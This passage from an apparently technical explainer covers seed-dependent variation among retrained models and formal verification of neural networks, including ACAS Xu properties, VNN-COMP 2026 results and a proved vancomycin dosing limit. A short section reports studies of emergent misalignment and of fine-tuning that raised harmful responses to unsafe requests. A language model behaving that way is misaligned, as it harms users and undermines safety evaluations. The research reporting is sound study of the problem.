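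Across the 100 models, the correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The models did about equally well on the ordinary task, where their ratings correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun referred to, accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent and the gender correlation from 0.26 to 0.51. In both tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the stereotype, so a model did not need a strong stereotype to score well.

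Models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, especially in the pronoun task. Many developers start from a pretrained model released by another organisation. They can change the seed of their own fine-tuning, but part of the model's behaviour may depend on the pretraining seed that organisation chose.

### Defects that every copy shares

In the random-feature models, nearly all of a model's weakness was specific to that model, but in real networks all the copies share much of it. The average stress-test score across copies measures the shared weakness, and the spread around that average measures how much depends on the seed. Pixelation cut ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. A developer who retrained the network 50 times and kept the copy that handled pixelated pictures best would recover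 only a small part of the loss.

Models retrained with the same pipeline may share a weakness because the task has become harder, as when pixelation destroys information that any classifier would need. The weakness may also come from the training data, as with the surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions. Underspecification causes neither problem, and changing the random seed would not fix them.

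McCoy and colleagues found many shared errors on ordinary held-out examples. All 100 copies labelled 6,526 of the 9,815 sentence pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly. Those 526 make up about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. Some had doubtful labels in the data set, and others required counting or knowledge of the world. For example, all 100 copies failed to label as a contradiction a pair in which one sentence divides load time into two named components and the other says it has three parts. An answer can therefore be wrong even when 100 separately fine-tuned models agree on it.

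Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues complicates the distinction between shared defects and underspecification. They trained 15 versions of a model that reads hospital records every six hours and predicts whether a patient will develop an acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The versions used three types of network unit, with five seeds for each, and had similar held-out scores. The researchers wanted to know whether the models responded to patients' physiology or to hospital routine, which can also indicate risk because doctors often order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who already worry them.

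The researchers shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between versions widened. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times. The models therefore all tended to use the routine as a clue, but the seed affected how strongly each one relied on it.

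In a preliminary test, the researchers then trained a model without the time of day, and it performed just as well on held-out data. Accurate prediction therefore did not require the time, even though the pipeline tended to produce models that used it. When all the models from a pipeline share a defect, an equally accurate model without that defect may still exist, but finding one may require changing the pipeline.

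### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

A recent study of speech recognition found a similar pattern in a newer model than ResNet-50 or BERT. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned parts of Granite-Speech-2B, which connects an audio network to a language model. They did this six times on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with a different seed each time. Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

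Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The six copies' rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

Common Voice is also harder, and error rates tend to vary more on hard recordings. Ginjala and colleagues therefore divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate. The result was 1.1 per cent for easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7 per cent for difficult ones and 18.6 per cent for Common Voice. Difficulty accounts for part of the increase, but they attribute most of it to the change in speech source.

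The copy with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice, so a developer who chose among the six by held-out score would have deployed the worst one for volunteers' speech. With six copies and such tiny differences on LibriSpeech, this could easily be a coincidence, and it does not show that better held-out scores generally go with worse performance elsewhere. It does show that choosing a model by held-out score can give little protection against poor performance on other data.

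The seed also affected how fairly the copies worked for different groups of speakers. The researchers compared error rates by ethnicity on a second data set. Black and African American speakers had the highest error rate at every audio compression setting tested, so the copies shared this defect, but its size varied with the seed. The error rate for this group differed by up to 4.68 points between copies. The usual margin of error for a single copy, which allows only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide, so a report based on one training run would have left out most of the uncertainty.

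To test whether a small test set caused the variation, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The margin of error for their main measure of the gap between accents shrank to a ninth of its width, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the copies treat accents differently, although most of the variation in this measure reflected differences in the copies' overall accuracy.

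The seed mattered less with more training data. With 460 hours of speech, the seed caused more variation than the compression setting in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours from more varied recordings, it did so in only 6. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, trained with different seeds, differed by at most 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. These differences are smaller than those among the earlier six copies, but three copies will usually show a smaller range than six even when the underlying variation is the same.

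### Fine-tuned language models

Repeated runs of large language models are less common. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) made a larger comparison, using five fine-tuned copies for each combination of model and data set. The researchers scored how harmfully the copies responded to a standard set of unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination, though the size of the increase varied with the seed. The largest difference between seeds was in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

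A difference between seeds counts as underspecification only if the copies also have equal held-out scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds, and the copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek reasoning benchmark. The weakest copy also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 per cent of the time, against 10 and 3 per cent for the other two. An ordinary test would reveal this problem, which looks like an occasional bad run rather than underspecification. All three copies reasoned in Greek as intended, even though their accuracy varied.

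Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in response to unrelated requests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative outcomes of one such task by varying the learning schedule, which controls how much the weights change at each stage. They did not find strong runs that fitted the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. For this task, the bad behaviour seems to be a defect shared by runs that fit the data well, although the search may have missed a better solution.

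*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports that the phenomenon was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The figures are hard to compare because the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. So even if retrained copies had equal rates, that would not show that they behave alike.

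### Evidence that pretraining is stable

The largest public set of repeated pretraining runs suggests that such runs produce similar models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared ten seeds for each size, 50 runs in all. The seed determined the starting weights and how the pipeline shuffled and grouped the training text. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests, internal representations of grammar and meaning, and the main phases of training were all highly consistent from run to run.

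Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest model size. Their training error jumped suddenly and their accuracy fell, so a developer checking ordinary performance would have noticed them. van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modelling is "largely stable". This finding challenges any claim that retraining usually produces a very different model.

The models' individual answers agree less than their averages. The researchers measured agreement between two copies with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If two copies spread their answers evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. On several of the harder tests, all the models did no better than guessing, so their equal accuracy shows only that none of them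 had learned the task.

Measures of gender bias also varied considerably between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' biases may not really differ. D'Amour and colleagues had attributed similar variation between BERT models to underspecification, partly because models from the same pretraining run resembled each other, which random noise in a test would not explain. Larger and better tests of bias could settle whether the PolyPythias models really differ, as the larger set of accented speech did for the speech recogniser.

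Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined five of the ten seeds more closely. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. They compared two copies' probabilities p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)),

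where the sum runs over all possible next tokens s. It is zero when the two copies make identical predictions.

The copies became more alike very early in training, while they were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use the surrounding text, and later slowly converged again. Their fit to the data improved throughout, even while they were growing apart. The larger models converged again faster, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started.

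If this trend continues at greater sizes, copies of a very large model could make nearly the same predictions on ordinary text, and underspecification would matter less in practice, at least for common inputs. For rare tokens, though, the copies' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the beginning, and predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives remained less stable than those for words such as "the" and "of". Most of this evidence comes from 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the training distribution. A test on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences showed a broadly similar pattern, but the study did not include stress tests designed to expose shortcuts like those in the BERT experiments.

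Copies can also behave alike for different internal reasons. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed several copies of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, trained from different random seeds, as they learned to resolve ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every copy, but the attention heads (components that relate one word to others) that mattered most were in different layers. An explanation of how one copy works may therefore not apply to another that performs equally well.

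### How much a few copies can reveal

Two models from the same pipeline that behave differently are enough to prove that the pipeline does not fully determine that behaviour. Showing that it does is much harder. If a pipeline produces a badly behaved model in one run out of ten on average, a set of five models will contain no bad ones 59 per cent of the time, and a set of ten will contain none 35 per cent of the time. Even after 50 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is nearly 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

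The seed is also only one of many arbitrary choices. Developers often choose the learning rate, the way of drawing the starting weights and the number of examples per training step out of habit. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying these would reveal a much larger set of equally good models, and call their own results a conservative indicator. In one experiment, they built 1,000 simple linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, varying which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers each model used. The models performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance on participants from other backgrounds varied far more, and their results on British participants predicted it poorly.

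The choice of stress tests also limits the results. In the BERT experiments, a model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, unless both tests measured the same weakness. Copies that agree on every available test may still differ on inputs that the tests leave out. For small control policies, researchers have instead used a verifier to compare retrained copies on every input in a stated range.

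Cost is the main obstacle to retraining large models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger models, and the largest repeated runs they mention produced ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos lacked the resources for enough fine-tuning runs in their own comparisons. They estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per training method to detect their largest effect reliably and about 40 for a smaller one. Each additional copy of a frontier model would require another full pretraining run, an expense that is hard to justify for a model nobody intends to use.

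A developer can repeat the cheaper fine-tuning stage, but the resulting models will share whatever the pretraining seed determined. D'Amour and colleagues advise applying a stress-test result only to the individual model tested, not to its architecture or training method. A developer who can afford only one pretraining run can still test the resulting model as thoroughly as resources allow, without knowing how another run would have turned out.

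## Proofs about one trained network over a stated range of inputs

A developer with only one copy of a model can also run a verifier on it, which covers every input in a stated range, not just those chosen for a stress test. For very small networks, the verifier's steps are short enough to follow by hand.

### Verifying A, B and C

Take again the three networks that agree on the training range from 0 to 1, with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0):

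- A(x) = ReLU(x)
- B(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)
- C(x) = ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose a user expects inputs between 0 and 2 and needs the output never to be negative. The specification is then that the output is at least 0 for every input x from 0 to 2.

In practice a verifier works with the negation of the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain. It searches for an input in the range whose output violates the requirement. For network B, that means an x that satisfies all of these conditions at once:

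0 ≤ x ≤ 2, u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x − 1), y = u − 3v, y < 0.

If no x satisfies them all, the property holds. Any x that does is a counterexample.

The next step is to bound the values that each unit can take. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight.

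In network A, the only unit's output lies between 0 and 2, so the network's output can't be negative, which proves the property for A. In network C, x − 2 lies between −2 and 0, so the second unit outputs zero throughout the range. C's output also lies between 0 and 2, which proves the property for C.

In network B, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0 − 3 × 1 = −3. This bound is inconclusive because it combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 2, and no single input produces both.

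When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. The natural place to split is x = 1, where B's second unit switches on. Between 0 and 1 that unit outputs zero, so B(x) = x and the property holds. Between 1 and 2 both units are on, and B(x) = x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − 2x, which falls from 1 to −1. The true minimum is therefore −1, and every x above 1.5 is a counterexample. For example, B returns −0.6 at x = 1.8, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

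If the user needs only inputs up to 1.4, B passes. Interval bounds again fail at first, giving a lower bound of −1.2. After the split, the output is x on the first part and at least 0.2 on the second.

| Network | Range | Interval lower bound | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | Proof |
| B | 0 to 2 | −3 | −1 | Counterexample, e.g. 1.8 |
| B | 0 to 1.4 | −1.2 | 0 | Proof after splitting |
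| C | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | Proof |

The verifier distinguished B from A and C using inputs between 1 and 2, which the training distribution never produces. It needed only the weights and a requirement, not labelled examples from that range. C passes on the range from 0 to 2 but still returns −7 at x = 3. The proof about C is correct, but it covers only inputs from 0 to 2, so it does not protect a user if an input of 3 arrives.

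### Tighter bounds and more cases

Interval bounds are loose because they lose track of the fact that different units depend on the same input. A more precise method, CROWN, bounds each unit by straight lines. If a unit's input z can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On the range from 0 to 2, the input to B's second unit runs from −1 to 1, so the unit's output is at most x/2. Therefore B(x) ≥ x − 3x/2 = −x/2, which is never below −1. On the range from 0 to 1.4, the same formula shows that the second unit's output is at most 2x/7, so B(x) ≥ x − 6x/7 = x/7. This proves the property on the shorter range without any split.

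The difference between interval bounds and CROWN's can become very large in deeper networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds with interval bounds at some intermediate layers of three networks that recognise handwritten digits. The final bounds of the shallowest network changed only by rounding error, but those of the deepest moved by as much as 792, which left them valid but far too wide to be of much use. Albarghouthi remarks that abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval bounds, can make "stupid mistakes" through severe over-approximation and still work well in practice.

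Some verifiers compute bounds once and report "unknown" if those don't settle the question. These are sound but incomplete. A complete verifier for ReLU networks goes on to split the problem, usually by picking a unit that could be on or off and treating each possibility as a separate case. It recomputes the bounds in each case, drops the cases that are settled and splits the rest again. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when every case is settled, a counterexample is found or time runs out. With k undecided units there may be up to 2ᵏ cases. A network with 300 of them could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only when the bounds are tight enough to settle large groups of cases together.

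### Local robustness

The requirement was easy to state for A, B and C. For a picture classifier, researchers most often verify local robustness, as in the earlier example of the handwritten digit. A network is locally robust at an example x₀ if it assigns the correct class to every input x for which |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, where ε is a small distance. Researchers can also use other measures of distance.

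VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers attempt the same problems under the same time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. One of them labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. With ε = 2/255, which allows each colour value to move by up to two steps on a scale of 255, a leading verifier proved local robustness for 66.0 per cent of the pictures and reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on another 6.6 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for ε = 8/255, labelled only 57.2 per cent of the pictures correctly and was provably robust on 35.5 per cent. Among these networks, at least, robustness over larger neighbourhoods came with considerably lower ordinary accuracy.

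Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one picture, but the share of successful proofs also supports a statistical estimate for new pictures, as a held-out score does. Under the usual conditions for a held-out test, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the first network is provably robust around at least 64.8 per cent of pictures from the training distribution. This bound applies only to new pictures from that distribution.

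The neighbourhoods are usually much too small to cover unfamiliar kinds of picture. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, blurring it or pixelating it will typically change many of its values by more than two steps. The pictures on which D'Amour and colleagues' retrained copies differed most therefore lie mostly outside any neighbourhood of this size. Some ranges stated in physical terms are also too small. One set of problems in the competition concerns a camera that moves through a room, but the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

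Researchers have tried to describe larger and more realistic changes. In another set of problems, a second network generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must show that the classifier correctly labels every version the generator can produce within a given range. Several verifiers settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. Such a proof covers larger changes than one about a small box around a picture, but its value depends on whether the generator can produce the distortions that occur in use.

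People can also formalise requirements other than robustness. One that Bollig gives is fairness, for example that a network should disregard sensitive characteristics when it helps to allocate credit or jobs. The competition also includes networks that must give a higher output for a higher input, and networks that plan electricity supply and must respect the physical limits of the grid.

### The ACAS Xu networks

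Specifications can cover wider ranges when a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed a very large table of scores for possible encounters, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified them in *Reluplex*, which introduced one of the first sound and complete verifiers for such networks.

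Every network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to that of the user's own aircraft
- the speed of the user's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder.

The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

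There are 45 networks, one for each combination of two further quantities: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, which has nine. Each network learned a different part of the table, so they are not retrained copies of one another. That difference may be why one network passes a check that another fails.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. The third describes an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the user's aircraft, with both aircraft above stated speeds. The network must not output the advisory "clear of conflict" in that situation. This single specification covers infinitely many encounters because it applies to ranges of five continuous inputs.

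In the 2026 competition, verifiers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on a single network, which makes 186 cases. Three verifiers settled every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks that pass | Networks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 0 |
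| 2 | The same | "Clear" does not have the worst score | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Advice is not "clear" | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Advice is not "clear" | 42 | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 1 |
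| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | 0 |

A counterexample doesn't always mean the network is at fault. The same three networks fail properties 3 and 4, and all three are for encounters in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay safely separated in altitude for a long time. "Clear" may well be reasonable advice there, and Katz and colleagues had left those three networks out when they checked the two properties. The failures of property 2 are harder to excuse. Most of the networks give "clear of conflict" the worst of the five scores in some encounters with a distant, slow intruder.

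The proofs are exact, but their ranges are narrow where the danger is greatest. Property 3, for example, does not constrain the advice when the intruder is 1,900 feet away. All ten properties also concern single pieces of advice, but a flight depends on a sequence of them.

Verification has become much faster since 2017. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per case, and the verifier PyRAT completed each of the 45 proofs of property 1 in less than three seconds.

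### A dosing network inside a larger proof

A proof about one output at a time is more useful if it implies something about the whole system over time. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Vancomycert*, using a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units, and its inputs are the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The training data came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a simple rule chose a dose every 12 hours.

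Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit L, however many doses the network gives. Neural network verifiers can't handle this statement directly because it involves exponential curves and an unlimited number of steps. They therefore divided the work between a verifier and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a human-written mathematical proof.

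In their model of the body, a dose D adds the following concentration to the blood after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The timing of the peak does not depend on the dose, and its height is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as κD, where κ is a constant for a given patient. The requirement on the network's dose f(c), at a current concentration c, is then

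c + κ·f(c) ≤ L for every c from 0 to L.

For instance, if the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 14, the new dose must add no more than 6 at its peak. This requirement only multiplies the network's output by a constant, which a verifier can handle. The verifier Marabou checked it for all ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre.

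The step from one dose to all later doses is an induction. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. The new dose can't take it over the limit, even at its peak. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so the earlier doses have already peaked and their contribution can only fall. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the argument repeats. Sirman and colleagues checked this proof in the proof assistant Rocq. It holds for any function f that meets the requirement, so a developer who retrained the network would need to repeat only the verifier's part.

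This is a stronger result than a proof about single outputs, and it covers combinations of age, weight and symptoms that never occurred in the simulation. Its limits are also considerable:

- **Purpose.** The theorem rules out overdoses under the model and does not show that the treatment works. A network that gave almost no drug would pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients.
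- **The model of the body.** It treats the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. The constants for the patient also enter the verifier's check as fixed numbers, so a patient with different constants needs a new check.
- **Drug already in the blood.** The formal definition of total concentration adds up only the doses that the network has given. A similar argument should work for drug left over from earlier treatment, provided that its concentration is already falling, but the theorem does not include it.
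- **Trust in the tools.** The proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer as an assumption and does not check it, so an error in the verifier, or in the software that connects the two, could invalidate the result.

A network can also be trained towards a specification by adding a penalty for violations to the loss. Sirman and colleagues mention this possibility but do not cover it. They report training the network with an ordinary fit to the simulated doses, and the verifier's check established the property.

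### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a method for solving one of them quickly would give a quick method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

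The proof translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks. Solving one means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network outputs 1 minus the sum of all such units, so its output is 1 only if every clause is true.

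Inputs between 0 and 1 could meet the condition on the first output without solving the puzzle, so a second output excludes them. It adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all the variables. This expression is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the sum is at most 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether any input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 therefore solves the puzzle. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

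This worst-case result means that, unless most experts are wrong about NP, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks. It doesn't show whether those include the networks people train. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind, encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables. A hundred variables have more than 10³⁰ combinations of values, yet four verifiers solved every puzzle within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. The puzzles were randomly generated, though, and random puzzles are often much easier than the hardest ones.

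NP-completeness also does not limit incomplete verifiers, which can compute their bounds quickly but sometimes return "unknown". Developers can also look for networks that are easier to verify. Albarghouthi describes a theoretical result that a network on which interval bounds fail has a near-equivalent on which they succeed, but the construction of this second network is likely to be exponential in size. The practical alternative is to train for verifiability, as with the six image classifiers, which reduces accuracy.

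### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition gives the broadest view of what is feasible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers on 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 467 networks and 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases (94 per cent), finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

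| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Electricity supply | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
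| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 picture classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall success rate depends on which cases were included, so it is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a new problem. Nearly a third of the cases come from the very small sentence classifiers, and without them the rate is 91 per cent. The people who proposed some of the other sets had removed the cases that simple methods could prove, which lowers the rate. The set built from the six image classifiers deliberately includes hard cases, and α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of its 60.

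A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the verifier proved all 18 of its cases. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, combine their inputs through operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU is. The number of inputs that can vary also affects the difficulty. Another set includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer components, but only five input numbers vary. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases in that set.

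A reported proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding matters. The competition does not yet require similar evidence for a proof, although the organisers call this a long-term goal. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 cases, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

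On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT received full credit because nobody produced a counterexample to any of them. But the set's designers had removed most cases where standard attacks could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other sets, so its additional proofs need independent confirmation.

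Large language models are far beyond this scale. The two vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. The 8-billion-parameter speech model that Ginjala and colleagues retrained is about 100,000 times as large. Memory is one obstacle, because a verifier must store coefficients for its bounds as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin nearly halved the peak memory for one very wide network by dividing the work between two processors. Dividing the work makes room for larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases a complete verifier may have to split.

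The specification is an obstacle too. No set in the 2026 competition required a verifier to prove anything about the text that a language model generates. The closest are the sentence classifiers, which are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. To state a requirement, the researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier then had to show that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

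More than 60 per cent of these boxes contained a counterexample, although the researchers had trained the classifiers to resist such failures. Some counterexamples may be lists of numbers that no sentence produces. A successful proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that supplies its input, so there is no guarantee for a new wording that the language model places outside the box.

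## Properties that hold on every input, built in or proved afterwards

A proof over a stated range covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tested. Whether it also covers "unanticipated" inputs depends on the meaning of that word, which people use in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "unanticipated input"

Sometimes an input is unfamiliar only because nobody listed it. The third ACAS Xu property concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. No engineer wrote down the encounter at 1,637 feet with one particular pair of speeds, and perhaps no simulation ever produced it. But if its five input values lie within the stated ranges, the proof still covers it.

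At 1,900 feet the same intruder is outside the stated range. The proof is still of some use there because its conditions are explicit. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the five inputs with their ranges during flight and switch to a backup system whenever one falls outside. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend the general approach of looking for assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the requirement, then having the system monitor them while it runs. This works poorly for a picture classifier whose proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods of known pictures, since almost every new photograph would fail the check.

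The requirement that matters may also be missing for an input inside the range. Suppose the intruder is 1,700 feet away and slightly to the left. The property forbids only the advice "clear of conflict", so a network that advises a strong left turn, towards the intruder, passes. A verifier can check the missing requirement on the same network, but only after someone writes it.

This gap is very hard to close for pictures and text, because the right answers have no mathematical definition. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying how a whole self-driving car should behave, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, instead of how one part of it should recognise people. This requirement is easy to state, but proving that the car meets it requires a model of the car's surroundings, and they doubt that anyone can list all the variables such a model would need for rush-hour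 traffic.

In the last sense, the new situation gives the network the same inputs as a familiar one. None of the vancomycin network's five inputs measures how well the kidneys work, so two patients can have the same five numbers even though one has failing kidneys, which clear the drug more slowly. The network must give both patients the same dose, even if the one with failing kidneys needs less. Neither a proof about the network nor retraining can change this. The designers would have to add an input, such as a measure of kidney function.

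A mistake in preparing the inputs can have the same effect. Software often rescales measurements before passing them to a network, and Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that this step is usually outside the network that the verifier checks. If the software treats feet as metres, the proof still holds for the numbers the network receives, but those numbers don't match the real encounter. CAISAR, their verification platform, lets users include calculations such as rescaling in the specification.

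### Requirements that need no right answers

A requirement that covers every input a model can receive also covers unfamiliar ones. Requirements about correct answers rarely cover every input, but some useful requirements don't refer to correct answers.

The simplest such property is a limit on the output. For example, an infusion pump should never be instructed to give a negative dose, whoever the patient is. A designer can ensure this by passing the network's output through a final ReLU. With this change, network C from the earlier examples returns 0 instead of −7 at x = 3. That respects the limit but is still wrong, because the task was to return x.

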